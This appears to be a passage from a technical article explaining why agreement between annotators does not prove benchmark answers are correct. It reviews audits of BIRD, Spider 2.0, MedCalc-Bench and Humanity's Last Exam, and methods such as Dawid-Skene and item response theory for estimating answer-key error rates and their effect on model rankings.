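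Benchmark papers therefore usually calculate kappa or AC1 for verdicts on proposed answers, as BIRD-History, BanTMedQA and Khan and Farea do. In *AnyGroundBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find described events or objects in videos, a second annotator reviewed earlier decisions about whether the annotations were acceptable. The second annotator agreed with 91% of those decisions, with an AC1 of 0.879. These figures don't measure how closely two people would agree if each marked the video from scratch.

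When both clinic experts accept the wrong answer of 24, they add one case to the "both accept" cell, just as they would for a correct answer. The table does not record the answer that either expert would have calculated alone.

To measure agreement on the answers, a benchmark builder can have a random sample of questions annotated independently. The match rate is then the clearest statistic. If 85 of 100 answers match, the 95% confidence interval is about 77% to 91%, and the builder can start by examining the 15 questions whose answers differ.

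## What agreement between annotators says about correctness

If 85 of two experts' 100 independent answers match, the other 15 prove that somebody made mistakes. When a question has only one right answer, two different answers can't both be right, so each mismatch contains at least one error. The experts therefore made at least 15 errors in 200 answers, an average error rate of at least 7.5%. In general, if Po is the observed agreement,

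average error rate of the two annotators ≥ (1 − Po) / 2

One expert may have made all 15 errors and the other none. We can't calculate a maximum number of errors in the same way, because both experts could be wrong on any number of the 85 questions where their answers match. High agreement therefore doesn't limit how many answers are wrong, although low agreement does prove that there is a problem.

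This minimum depends on observed agreement, not on kappa. The balanced and skewed reviews in the last section had kappas of 0.80 and 0.44, but the experts agreed on 90% of the answers in both, so the minimum average error rate was 5% for each. Readers can't calculate this minimum from a paper that reports only kappa.

### Two annotators who are each 90% accurate

The two independent experts from the last section each judge 90% of proposed answers correctly. They are both right on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the answers and both wrong on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so they agree on 82%. Of the verdicts they agree on, 1/82, or about 1.2%, are wrong.

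If they instead make exactly the same mistakes, they agree on every answer and kappa is 1, but 10% of their verdicts are wrong.

The formula for errors shared by two models also applies to people, so it can cover the cases between these extremes. The kappas below assume that half of the proposed answers are sound and that the annotators are as accurate on sound answers as on faulty ones.

| Correlation between the annotators' errors | Agreement | Kappa | Wrong verdicts among those they agree on |
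|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 82% | 0.64 | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 86% | 0.71 | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 89% | 0.78 | 5.2% |
| 0.8 | 96% | 0.93 | 8.5% |
| 1 (identical) | 100% | 1.00 | 10% |

Both annotators are 90% accurate in every row, so a builder who picked the pair with the highest kappa would get the worst labels.

Agreement is much better evidence of correctness when the builder has a separate reason to think that the annotators' errors are independent, because higher agreement then means better labels. For example, two independent annotators who are each 95% accurate agree on 90.5% of the answers, and only 0.3% of the verdicts they agree on are wrong.

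Kappa can also be about 0 for annotators who are usually right, such as the two in the last section who reject 5% of the answers at random. If 95% of the answers are sound, each of them gives the right verdict 90.5% of the time. Artstein and Poesio (2008) discuss a similar case in their survey of agreement statistics, *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, and defend the low value. Reliable annotators must be able to tell the categories apart, and people who accept nearly everything haven't shown that they can.

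Unrelated mistakes rarely produce the same number, so if two experts separately calculate a mean wait of 24 minutes, either 24 is right or something led them both to the same mistake.

### Why people make the same mistake

Flawed guidelines can lead annotators to agree on a wrong answer. If the clinic benchmark's guidelines told experts to count blank cells as zero, every careful expert would return 24, and a careless one who ignored the rule might return 30. Artstein and Poesio recommend using more than two annotators, partly because two may happen to share an odd reading of the guidelines. Extra annotators help when people misread sound guidelines, but they will repeat a mistake in the guidelines themselves.

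When annotators discuss practice questions during training and settle on one interpretation, their agreement rises whether or not that interpretation is right. Artstein and Poesio warn that long-term collaborators may agree because they know the project's purpose rather than because the written instructions are clear.

Annotators may also lack the same piece of knowledge. Two data analysts could both add up a hospital's admissions without knowing that the hospital records each transfer between wards as a new admission. Their totals would match but be too high, and a hospital administrator would spot the error at once.

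Finally, both annotators may see the same incomplete evidence. Wang and Sang (2026), in *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring*, studied software that fails to recognise some of a language model's requests to run a tool. They counted the missed requests with a classifier that searches the model's output, and checked the classifier by having people label 98 outputs. The first annotator saw at most 2,400 characters of each output. The second saw all the stored text, which was at most 4,000 characters per output.

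The two annotators disagreed on 12 of the 97 outputs that both labelled, and kappa was 0.736. On the 62 outputs that looked the same to both, they disagreed only once, and kappa was 0.967. The other 11 disagreements were all on longer outputs. The researchers' audit found that the first annotator had often mistaken a block of code for a final answer and stopped reading. In one case the request began at character 2,585, so the first annotator could not have seen it.

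The different cut-offs were accidentally useful because they helped produce disagreements that the researchers could investigate. If both annotators had seen only 2,400 characters, both would have missed that late request and counted as agreeing.

The 4,000-character limit was harder to notice because it applied to both annotators and the classifier, so none of them could see a request that came after it. Ten of the 98 outputs reached the limit, all from the largest of the five models. The kappa of 0.967 is not evidence about those ten, since it covers only outputs short enough for both annotators to see the same text. The classifier had found missed requests in 80 of 100 outputs from the largest model. The limit could make that count too low and the classifier's false alarms could make it too high, so Wang and Sang don't claim to know the direction of the error.

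The same study shows how a review can raise agreement without confirming that the labels are right. Before the second annotator joined, the researchers re-examined the 13 outputs on which the first annotator and the classifier had disagreed. Ten labels changed, all to match the classifier, and kappa rose from 0.713 to 0.936. The review could only raise agreement, because nobody re-examined the outputs on which the two already agreed. Wang and Sang therefore reject the higher figure as a measure of reliability.

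A third person later reviewed all 15 outputs on which the two annotators and the classifier weren't unanimous, and disagreed with the classifier on six. The estimated share of the classifier's detections that were real requests fell from 95% after the first review to 90% after this one.

### Two consistent panels that disagree

Kappa measures how much annotators agree with each other (reliability), not whether their labels are correct (validity). The two are easy to confuse. For example, Craggs and McGee Wood (2005) found a coding manual for telephone conversations that described kappa as a way to "assess labelling accuracy".

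Artstein and Poesio treat reliability as a precondition for validity. If annotators are inconsistent, either some of them are wrong or the categories don't suit the data. But consistent annotators aren't necessarily right, since two witnesses "may well share the same prejudice while still being objectively wrong".

*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) used SummEval, a set of 1,600 summaries produced by 16 systems from 100 news articles. Three experts and five crowdworkers had rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Narayanan had a language model rate the same summaries and compared its scores with each panel's average.

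| | Three experts | Five crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|
| Model's average correlation with the panel | 0.55 | 0.04 |
| Reliability of the panel's average coherence rating | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Variation in ratings explained by which system wrote the summary | 18% to 34% | about 1% |

The model would look like a fairly good judge to a researcher who had only the expert ratings, and useless to one who had only the crowd ratings. Both panels were reliable. A reliability of 0.83 means that the average rating from another panel of the same kind should correlate with the first panel's average at about 0.83.

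Random noise in the ratings can't explain the gap between the model's correlation with the experts and its correlation with the crowdworkers. The usual correction for noise divides each correlation by the square root of the panel's reliability. For coherence, this raises the correlation with the experts from 0.57 to 0.64, and with the crowdworkers from 0.030 to 0.033. The gap also can't be explained by the model being too weak to predict the crowd's ratings, because the experts' average predicted them no better than the model did.

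The crowdworkers' ratings varied with the article but hardly distinguished between the systems, which is what a benchmark for comparing summarisation systems is meant to do. Reliability limits how well a set of ratings can correlate with anything else (here to √0.83, or 0.91), but it doesn't guarantee any correlation.

Unlike the crowdworkers, the experts rated the summaries twice, and in the second round they could see each other's first scores. SummEval reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.49 for the crowdworkers, 0.41 for the experts' first round and 0.71 for their second. Choosing the panel with the higher agreement after the first round would therefore have meant choosing the crowdworkers.

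Narayanan doesn't identify the cause of the gap or claim that either panel is right. Two panels would probably differ less on data-analysis questions, because rating writing leaves more room for opinion than calculating a mean waiting time. Still, "consistency" in SummEval means that a summary's facts match the article, which is largely a factual matter, and the two panels' average ratings for it had a correlation of only 0.006.

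### When less agreement means better labels

Two annotators who agree less often than another pair can still be right more often when they do agree. Artstein and Poesio illustrate this with two stock analysts, an optimist who tends to recommend buying and a pessimist who tends to recommend selling. They often disagree, but a recommendation that both make deserves more trust than one shared by two like-minded analysts.

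The same can happen when experts review a benchmark. Suppose 500 of 1,000 proposed answers are right. A lenient expert accepts 98% of the right answers and 30% of the wrong ones, while a strict expert accepts 70% of the right answers and 2% of the wrong ones. Each judges 84% of the answers correctly. Two other experts are also 84% accurate, but they are equally accurate on right and wrong answers. All four experts err independently.

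| | Lenient and strict pair | Two balanced experts |
|---|---|---|
| Verdicts on which they agree | 692 | 731 |
| Answers both accept | 346 | 366 |
| Wrong answers among these | 3 (0.9%) | 13 (3.5%) |
| Kappa | 0.43 | 0.46 |

The lenient and strict experts agree less often, but they let through about a quarter as many wrong answers, because the strict expert has to accept each answer and accepts very few wrong ones.

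This example is relevant to the choice between kappa and an older statistic, Scott's pi. Pi calculates chance agreement from the two annotators' pooled label frequencies, and kappa uses each annotator's own. Artstein and Poesio recommend pi or Krippendorff's alpha for measuring whether other people could repeat the labelling, but they argue that kappa helps in judging how far to trust the labels on which annotators agree. In the example, the lenient and strict pair have a pi of 0.38, which is lower than their kappa because kappa takes their opposite tendencies into account. But their kappa is still lower than that of the balanced pair, whose agreed labels are worse.

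### Random and systematic disagreement

Many researchers treat a kappa of 0.8 as proof that labels are good enough. Reidsma and Carletta (2008), in *Reliability Measurement without Limits*, tested this rule on simulated data with known correct labels. They created 3,000 items with five possible labels, then added errors to the labels to imitate human annotators. They varied the number of errors to make 200 versions with kappas from 0 to 1. For each version, they trained a small neural network on 2,000 of the flawed labels and tested it on the other 1,000 items, once against the flawed labels and once against the correct ones.

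When the label errors were random, the network was more accurate than its test score indicated. It couldn't learn the errors because they had no pattern, so it was often right where the label was wrong, and those correct answers were scored as mistakes.

The result was different when the simulated annotators overused one label. The network learned to overuse it too, and at low kappas this raised its score on the flawed test labels. If the right labels were easy to predict from the data, the network's measured accuracy was too high only when kappa was below about 0.55, but if they were hard to predict, it could be too high even with a kappa above 0.8.

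A model usually hasn't trained on a benchmark's answer key, but systematic errors in the key can still raise its score if it tends to make the same errors as the people who wrote the key. Kappa doesn't distinguish these errors from random ones.

Reidsma and Carletta therefore advise researchers to look for patterns in the disagreements. They suggest testing whether one annotator's label predicts the other's on the items where the two differ. If it does, the disagreements aren't just noise. This test doesn't work with only two labels, because each annotator's label on a disputed item determines the other's. A builder can instead check whether most of the disagreements go in one direction, as they did in AStockArena. Neither method can find errors that both annotators made.

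Artstein and Poesio respond that reliability studies have another purpose: checking that annotations capture something real, whether or not a program can learn from them. In their own projects, labels were of reasonable quality only when agreement scores were above 0.8, but they doubt that one threshold suits every purpose. They also accept that you can't use a statistic to decide whether guidelines are meaningful, calling that decision "ultimately a qualitative one".

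### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

It seems impossible to measure annotators' accuracy without knowing any right answers, but under certain assumptions a researcher can estimate it from the labels alone. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, introduced a method for patient records, where several people may record different answers and nobody knows the true one. It usually works like this:

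1. Give each item a provisional label, such as the majority choice.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with the provisional ones to estimate how often that person makes each kind of error.
3. Recalculate how likely each label is to be right, giving more weight to annotators with low error rates.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the estimates stop changing.

A simplified case shows why this can work. Suppose annotators A, B and C make errors independently and are equally accurate on both of two labels. If two of them have accuracies a and b, their agreement is ab + (1 − a)(1 − b). Rearranging this gives

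2 × agreement − 1 = (2a − 1)(2b − 1)

| Pair | Agreement | 2 × agreement − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 86% | 0.72 |
| A and C | 68% | 0.36 |
| B and C | 66% | 0.32 |

Multiplying the first two values and dividing by the third gives the square of A's term: 0.72 × 0.36 / 0.32 = 0.81. The term is therefore 0.9, so A is 95% accurate. The same calculation gives 90% for B and 70% for C. These results hold only if all three do better than guessing, because the three values would be the same if each annotator's accuracy and error rate were swapped.

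Agreement between two annotators isn't enough to determine how accurate each one is. With two possible labels, 82% agreement fits two people who are each 90% accurate, but also one who is perfect and another who is 82% accurate. If error rates differ by label, there are five unknowns: the true share of one label and two error rates per annotator. The annotators' labels can form only four combinations, whose frequencies give three independent numbers. With three annotators, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) sets out the conditions, including independent errors, under which three or more annotators are enough.

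The calculation can give the wrong accuracies if the annotators' errors aren't independent. Suppose all three annotators are 90% accurate, but A and B always make the same mistakes while C errs independently. A and B agree on every item, and each agrees with C on 82%. The calculation then gives 100% accuracy for A and B and 82% for C, because it counts A and B's shared mistakes as correct and C's disagreements with them as errors.

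Gorbett and colleagues used Dawid and Skene's method to estimate an upper limit on how often two models accept the same false claim. They warn that this limit can fall below the rate they measured with real labels, because the method can count agreement on a false claim as evidence that the claim is true.

Dawid and Skene's method can still be much better than a majority vote when annotators tend to make different errors. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) reports a simulation in which annotators missed items that belonged in a category more often than they wrongly included others. With three annotators per item, majority voting recovered 79.4% of the correct labels, and Dawid and Skene's method recovered 88.1%. Two of the twelve simulated annotators were wrong more often than right, which made the simulation unusually favorable to the method.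 In a separate test without those two, its advantage was only 3.0 to 3.5 percentage points.

*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an extension called GLAD, which also estimates each item's difficulty. This makes sense because even independent annotators tend to fail on the same hard questions. But when everyone makes the same mistake on a question, GLAD cannot distinguish that question from an easy one that everyone got right.

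### When both answers are defensible

The minimum error rate at the start of this section applies only if each question has a single right answer, and for many tasks that isn't true. People can reasonably differ about whether a joke is offensive or a summary is well written, and some researchers, including Barbara Plank, argue that such disagreement is information worth keeping. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) makes this objection to Dawid and Skene's method, which assumes one true label per item. On two sets of safety ratings, the method treated legitimate disagreement as incompetence. According to the paper, it is still the right tool when disagreement comes from error.

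A factual question can also have more than one defensible answer if its wording is ambiguous. Suppose the clinic benchmark asks for the standard deviation of the eight recorded waits. Dividing the sum of squared differences from the mean by eight and taking the square root gives 11.3 minutes, while dividing by seven instead gives 12.1. The first is right if these visits are the whole group of interest, and the second is the usual choice if they are a sample from a larger group. By default, NumPy divides by eight and pandas by seven. Two experts could therefore give different answers without either making a mistake.

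But a benchmark that stores only 12.1 will still mark a reasonable answer as wrong, so the question counts towards the key error rate. The builder should state which standard deviation to use or accept both answers. Agreement doesn't rule out this kind of ambiguity, because two experts who both use pandas will get 12.1 and may never notice the choice.

A builder can separate ambiguity from error by asking the two experts to explain their answers, then checking whether anything in the question or data rules one answer out. For the mean waiting time, the word "recorded" and the note about blank cells rule out 24. Nothing in the standard deviation question rules out either answer. If 6 of the 15 mismatches in the first example turn out to be ambiguous, the remaining 9 still mean that the experts' average error rate is at least 9/188, or 4.8%, on the 94 questions not known to be ambiguous.

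Subjectivity is a poor justification for low agreement on a benchmark that stores one answer per question. If the experts' differences are legitimate, the questions need to be reworded or scored differently.

### What agreement is good for

Agreement between annotators is a good test of written guidelines. If two people working separately from the same instructions often reach different answers, the instructions probably leave too much open. The benchmark's builder can then sort the mismatches by cause and rewrite the rules responsible. The next test should use new questions and preferably new annotators, because the first pair may have learned things from discussing their mismatches that were never added to the guidelines.

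The individual mismatches are often more useful than the overall figure because they help experts spend their limited time on questions that are unclear, difficult or wrongly answered. Artstein and Poesio likewise encourage researchers to treat agreement studies as a tool for analysis, not just a requirement for publication.

Agreement can also show that a procedure is repeatable. In many projects, two people label a small sample and one of them labels the rest. If the sample is representative and the two worked independently, high agreement is evidence that the other person would have labelled the rest in much the same way. Artstein and Poesio limit this conclusion to annotators from the same population as the original ones. Another five SummEval crowdworkers would probably give ratings much like those of the first five, but three experts might not.

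## What audits of finished benchmarks have found

The BIRD database benchmark combined independent annotation, execution checks and expert review, so it is a good test of how well these steps work together. Most later audits found faults in a third to a half of the questions they examined.

BIRD has 12,751 questions on 95 databases, each with a reference query in SQL, the standard language for querying databases. Li, Hui and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLM Already Serve as A Database Interface?*, describe how the builders produced them:

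1. Experts wrote a description file for each database, explaining its columns and values.
2. Annotators who had passed an exam wrote the questions.
3. Two SQL annotators each wrote a query for the same question, without discussing it.
4. The builders ran both queries. If the results were identical, they kept the question, and experts chose the better query as the reference. Otherwise, experts helped to settle the difference.
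5. Experts confirmed that each query ran and returned a result, and that the question and its accompanying notes contained enough information to write the query.

Li and colleagues argued that comparing two skilled annotators' results greatly reduces errors, because the two are unlikely to get the same wrong result from a large database. That is a good argument when the annotators' mistakes are unrelated, but both worked from the same description file, and a mistake in it could mislead them both.

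A database of California schools has a column called rtype that distinguishes schools from school districts. The description marks this column as "unuseful", and several reference queries about schools do not filter out the districts, a mistake that two careful annotators would both have made if they trusted the description.

The notes attached to questions can mislead people in the same way. One question asks which state special schools have the most pupils in grades 1 through 12. According to its note, this "means K-12", so the reference query uses the K-12 enrolment column, which also counts kindergarten. Li and colleagues report that people matched the answer key on 93% of the hidden test questions with the notes and 72% without them. Many notes supply facts people need, such as the meaning of a code, but a wrong note can lead people to the key's answer just as effectively.

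### The three-stage audit

In January 2026, Jin and Zhu published an audit of two benchmarks. They examined the 498 distinct questions in BIRD Mini-Dev, an official subset of BIRD's development set, and the 121 questions in Spider 2.0-Snow that have public reference queries.

In the first stage, an AI agent built on OpenAI's o3 model examined every question. In each of up to 30 rounds, it wrote a query to test one aspect of the reference query, ran it on the database and used the result to choose the next test. It then wrote a report. In the second stage, two of the researchers independently judged every question the agent had flagged, and all four discussed any disagreements. In the third stage, they looked for the same mistakes in other questions about the same databases. For BIRD, they also added 161 faulty questions that SQL experts at Arcwise had listed in 2024.

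| | BIRD Mini-Dev | Spider 2.0-Snow |
|---|---|---|
| Questions audited | 498 | 121 |
| Flagged by the agent | 274 | 79 |
| Flags the researchers confirmed | 228 (83%) | 70 (89%) |
| Faulty questions after all three stages | 263 (52.8%) | 76 (62.8%) |

The researchers sorted the faults into four types. A question can have more than one.

| Type of error | BIRD | Spider | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
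| The query contradicts the question | 77 | 37 | The question excludes the two ends of a range, but the query includes them |
| The query misreads the data or its structure | 152 | 44 | The query treats people who edited a post as its owners |
| The domain knowledge is wrong | 28 | 9 | The query leaves out Formula 1 drivers marked "+1 Lap", who did finish the race |
| The question is ambiguous | 78 | 18 | The "doctor's diagnosis" could come from either of two tables |

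The second type is the most common in both benchmarks. These errors are hard to notice by reading the query alone, because it can look sensible until someone examines the data.

The totals warrant some caution. The researchers read the agent's explanation before judging each flag, which could have biased them toward agreeing with it, although they rejected 46 of the 274 flags on BIRD and ran their own queries. A faulty query can also return the right answer by luck. For example, the school with the most pupils from kindergarten to grade 12 may well also have the most in grades 1 to 12. The share of wrong stored answers is therefore probably somewhat lower than the share of faulty questions.

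### Why the error rates for BIRD differ so much

Arcwise's 161 faulty questions are 32.3% of Mini-Dev. Jin and Zhu started from those 161 and added 102 more, so their figure, 52.8%, could only be higher. The agent found 90 of the added questions, and the search for repeated mistakes found the other 12. Part of the difference between the two figures therefore comes from a longer search.

The error rate also depends on what counts as an error. Jin and Zhu count ambiguous questions and wrong notes as well as wrong queries. If they had ignored ambiguity, up to 78 questions would have dropped out of the count, and the error rate would have been between 37% and 52%, depending on how many of those questions also had another fault. Counting only the first two types would have given a rate between 32% and 46%. Someone who thinks a model should follow the K-12 note could reasonably call that question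 sound.

In *SALUS*, Zhou, Colaco and colleagues (2026) list earlier estimates of the error rate in BIRD's development set, which range from 6.9% (NL2SQL-BUGs) to 50.1% (SQLDriller). They also checked 200 random questions by hand.

| Audit | Questions | Share judged faulty |
|---|---|---|
| NL2SQL-BUGs | Development set | 6.9% |
| Arcwise | Mini-Dev | 32.3% |
| Zhou and colleagues | 200 random questions from the development set | 34.0% |
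| SQLDriller | Development set | 50.1% |
| Jin and Zhu | Mini-Dev | 52.8% |

Jin and Zhu also reviewed 100 random questions from the development set and corrected 48 of them. Chance alone would seldom produce a 14-point difference between two random samples of these sizes. The two teams used slightly different versions of the data, but the more likely explanation is that Jin and Zhu applied a stricter standard. Even within Zhou and colleagues' team, the two doctoral students who checked a larger set of 298 questions disagreed on about 14% of them, and two professors had to decide.

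Many errors can remain even after further human review. In November 2025, BIRD's builders released a new version of the development set after five doctoral students and several industry engineers had reviewed it. Of the 68 faulty questions in Zhou and colleagues' random sample, 47 were unchanged in the new version.

### MedCalc-Bench and Humanity's Last Exam

MedCalc-Bench asks for medical risk scores and similar calculations based on patient notes. Unlike BIRD's reference queries, which people wrote, its answers relied partly on GPT-4, which extracted the relevant facts from each note. A hand-written script for each of 55 calculators then computed the answer from those facts. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* estimates that at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers are wrong or impossible to compute. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused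 haemoglobin with albumin. One script counted part of the Glasgow Coma Scale twice and would repeat this error on every run.

The auditors had Gemini 2.5 Pro calculate each answer five times from the note and question alone. The runs agreed on 887 questions. For 220 of these, the new answer differed from the original by more than 5%, and the model classified another 66 as unanswerable because the note lacked information needed for the calculation. These 286 questions make up 27% of the test set.

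Physicians then recalculated 50 of the 286, with one physician per question. The new answers matched the physicians' answers on 37 questions (74%), and the original answers matched them on 10 (20%). The auditors drew these questions from a list ranked by how much the new and original answers differed, so the 20% does not measure the accuracy of the whole answer key.

The physicians' results also show that 27% is not a strict minimum. If the original answers were right on 20% of all 286 flagged questions, only about 229 (22%) would be wrong. However, some of those ten original answers may also have been wrong, because whole-number scores counted as a match if they were within one point. The true rate could also be above 27%, because the audit couldn't detect cases where Gemini repeated the original mistake and didn't count questions without an agreed answer.

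Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 very difficult questions from many fields. *HLE-Verified* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) checked them in two stages. First, outside experts judged each question, its answer and its written solution. Several models also attempted the question eight times. Internal experts then made the final decision and approved 668 questions unchanged. In the second stage, two expert teams independently proposed repairs to faulty questions. Models also generated repairs, and internal experts chose or combined the proposals to produce 1,143 revised questions. The remaining 689 went into an "uncertain" set, with a note on what kind of expert might resolve them.

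Probably fewer than 73% of the original questions were wrong, because some revisions corrected only the written solution, which doesn't affect a model's score, and many of the uncertain questions may be sound. The scores give a better idea of how many revisions mattered. Seven models gained 30 to 40 percentage points on text questions whose wording or answer had changed, and 8 to 12 points over all text questions. If the gains came only from the changed questions, these made up about a quarter of the text questions.

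Model attempts influenced which questions the experts reviewed and how they repaired them, so some of the gain could come from revising answers to be closer to what models tend to output. As a sensible precaution, Zhai and colleagues treated widespread model failure on a question as a reason to recheck it, but did not accept agreement among models as proof that an answer was correct.

### How auditors find suspicious questions

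An agent that queries the data can find faults that nobody would see by reading the question, such as a query that fails to add up an event's budget when the table has several rows for that event. But it can only find faults it tests for. Jin and Zhu's agent missed 23 of the 161 errors on Arcwise's list. In a separate test on the 298 questions Zhou and colleagues labelled, it found 83% of the faulty ones and wrongly flagged 19% of the sound ones.

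Another method needs no access to the data behind a question, only the answers of many models. It uses item response theory, which psychologists developed to analyse exams. The theory describes how the chance of a correct answer depends on a person's ability. Land and Bikel (2026), in *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, use this version for language models:

P(match) = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

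P(match) is the probability that a model's answer matches the reference answer. The model's ability is θ and the question's difficulty is b. The larger a is, the more abruptly the probability changes as ability passes b. The probability is c for a very weak model and d for a very strong one.

For a sound question, d should be close to 1, because a strong enough model nearly always finds the right answer. If the reference answer is wrong, strong models can score worse than weak ones. On a question with two options, for example, weak models that guess will match the wrong reference answer about half the time, while strong models will hardly ever match it. Land and Bikel therefore fitted the curve twice for each question, first with d fixed at 1 and then at 0, and flagged the question if the second curve fitted better.

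They applied this to seven benchmarks and the answers of 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had a wrong reference answer, excluding those with no clear right answer. One was a GSM8K problem in which Marin and Nancy each eat four apples a day for 30 days. The reference answer was 150 apples, but the correct answer is 240, which wasn't among the options in the multiple-choice version. The error had passed unnoticed from the original dataset into a later one.

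The 95% figure depends on verdicts by GPT-5.4, which read other models' arguments for and against each reference answer. The researchers reviewed the most suspicious questions by hand, but they warn that the models may share biases. A much simpler method, which ranks questions by how often the ten strongest models reject the reference answer, reached 91.5%. The more complex method also needs many models. With only 15, its precision among the top 100 questions fell from 98% to 85%.

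Item response theory can't detect a wrong key that every model matches, because the question looks like an easy one. It also can't show whether the key is wrong when every model misses the question. Land and Bikel removed both kinds of question before fitting the curves, then checked by hand the 27 questions on which every generative model had rejected the key. They judged 22 of the keys wrong and the other 5 questions subjective. The method can also flag a correct key when weak models guess and stronger ones pick the same tempting wrong option.

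Zhou and colleagues' system, SALUS, uses only four models. Each writes its own query for a question, and 44 simple rules compare these queries and their results with the reference. One kind of rule checks whether a "how many" question has a query that counts something. A statistical model estimates how reliable each rule is from the pattern of agreement among the rules. SALUS then uses its most confident verdicts to learn which of the four models are reliable on which kinds of query.

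On the 200 random questions, SALUS found 62 of the 68 faulty ones and wrongly flagged 15 of the 132 sound ones. It is weakest on errors that all four models share. In the larger set of 298, it found 127 of 134 wrong queries and all 14 ambiguous questions, but only 4 of 7 cases where the database contradicted itself. All four models had queried the same flawed data, so their answers often agreed with the reference.

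### Checking only the flagged questions

If people check only the questions a program flagged, they can remove its false alarms but can't find the errors it missed. The number of confirmed errors is therefore lower than the true number unless the program missed none.

The overlap between two audits gives a rough idea of how many errors remain. Jin and Zhu's agent found 138 of Arcwise's 161 errors, or 85.7%. If it found the same share of all the errors in Mini-Dev, its 228 confirmed errors imply a total of about 266 (228 / 0.857), close to the 263 in the final count. But this calculation assumes that the errors on Arcwise's list were no easier for the agent to find than the others. Both audits are likely to miss obscure errors, so the true total could be higher.

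Zhou and colleagues correct for both kinds of mistake. They use the 200 hand-checked questions to measure how often SALUS flags faulty questions and how often it flags sound ones:

true error rate = (share flagged − false alarm rate) / (detection rate − false alarm rate)

SALUS flagged 37.2% of the development set in the November 2025 version of BIRD. Adjusted for SALUS's detection rate of 86% and false alarm rate of 9%, the estimated share of faulty items is (0.372 − 0.09) / (0.86 − 0.09), or about 37%, with a 95% confidence interval of 30% to 43%. For the older Spider benchmark, the estimate is 27%, with an interval of 21% to 33%.

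A benchmark builder can also check a random sample of the unflagged questions. Suppose a program flags 200 of 1,000 questions and experts confirm 150 errors. Those errors alone give an error rate of 15%. If the experts also check 100 of the 800 unflagged questions and find 4 errors, then about 32 of the 800 are probably wrong. The estimated total is 182 errors, or 18%. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval runs from about 16% to 23%.

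The simplest method is to ignore the flags and check a random sample of the whole benchmark. Even a sample without any errors doesn't prove that the key is perfect. If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n questions is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n

If experts check a random sample of 300 questions and find no errors, the upper limit on the answer key's error rate is about 1%, at 95% confidence. If they check only 30 and find none, the error rate could still be nearly 10%. The upper limit is higher if they do find errors.

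| Errors found in 300 random questions | Error rate in the sample | 95% upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

These limits assume that the experts recognise every error in the sample. If they notice only 80%, finding no errors in a sample of 300 gives an upper limit of about 1.25% on the error rate. If they make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the answer key, they may find no errors, and a larger sample won't help. The experts therefore need to work out the answers themselves, preferably with a different method.

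### What wrong keys do to scores and ranks

A model's score on a flawed benchmark depends on how it does on both the sound questions and those with wrong keys. If e is the share of wrong keys, a is the model's accuracy on sound questions and m is how often it matches a wrong key, then

score = (1 − e) × a + e × m

Suppose 10% of the keys are wrong.

| | Right on sound questions | Matches wrong keys | Score |
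|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90% | 5% | 0.9 × 90% + 0.1 × 5% = 81.5% |
| Model B | 85% | 60% | 0.9 × 85% + 0.1 × 60% = 82.5% |

Model A scores five points higher than model B on the sound questions but ranks below it overall. With these accuracies and matching rates, B overtakes A once more than 8.3% of the keys are wrong. If both models matched 5% of the wrong keys, A's lead would shrink only from 5 points to 4.5.

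Wrong answer keys generally lower the scores of good models, but they change the ranking only if some models match the wrong answers much more often than others. The corrections in *HLE-Verified* raised all seven models' scores and left their order unchanged, except for separating two that had been tied.

The ranking on BIRD changed much more. Jin and Zhu ran 16 open-source systems on their 100 random questions before and after correcting 48 of the questions. The systems moved an average of five places and as many as nine. CHESS's score rose from 62% to 81%, which moved it from seventh place to a tie for first. OpenSearch-SQL fell from second to eleventh. GSR fell from fourth to thirteenth even though its score improved by 3% in relative terms, because other systems gained more.

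This is partly because several of the original reference queries counted duplicate rows, as the annotators had left out the SQL keyword DISTINCT. CHESS included the keyword and lost credit for correct answers. Another system, SFT CodeS-15B, omitted it on two of these questions and got credit for wrong answers until the queries were corrected. Its overall score fell from 56% to 52% after the correction.

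A hundred questions are too few to establish the true order of 16 systems. But each system was tested on the same 100 questions before and after the corrections, so a different choice of questions can't explain the changes in ranking. The ranking on the uncorrected sample had a rank correlation of 0.85 with the ranking on the full development set, but only 0.32 with the ranking on the corrected sample.

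Correcting only the SQL queries would not have been enough. With unclear questions and wrong notes left unchanged, the ranking had a correlation of 0.59 with the ranking from the full correction.

A model can also match wrong keys because they were in its training data. On the preference benchmarks in Land and Bikel's study, where models choose the better of several responses, Skywork-Reward V2 matched 78% of the keys that the method had flagged as wrong, while similar models matched 38%. Its training data may have included the benchmark's answers, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public benchmarks. The model's answers alone aren't enough to tell which, but such a high rate is a good reason to check for contamination.

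Zhou and colleagues estimate how large a lead on BIRD must be to be reliable, given the benchmark's faulty questions. Correcting one of the 1,534 development questions can change the gap between two systems by at most two correct answers, which happens if one system's answer becomes correct and the other's becomes incorrect. They assume that each of an estimated 564 faulty questions changes the gap by this maximum, in a random direction. The standard deviation of the total change is then 2 × √564 / 1,534, or 3.1 percentage points, so a lead must exceed about 5.1 points to be reliable at the 95% level. The top system did not lead any of the next 20 by that much.

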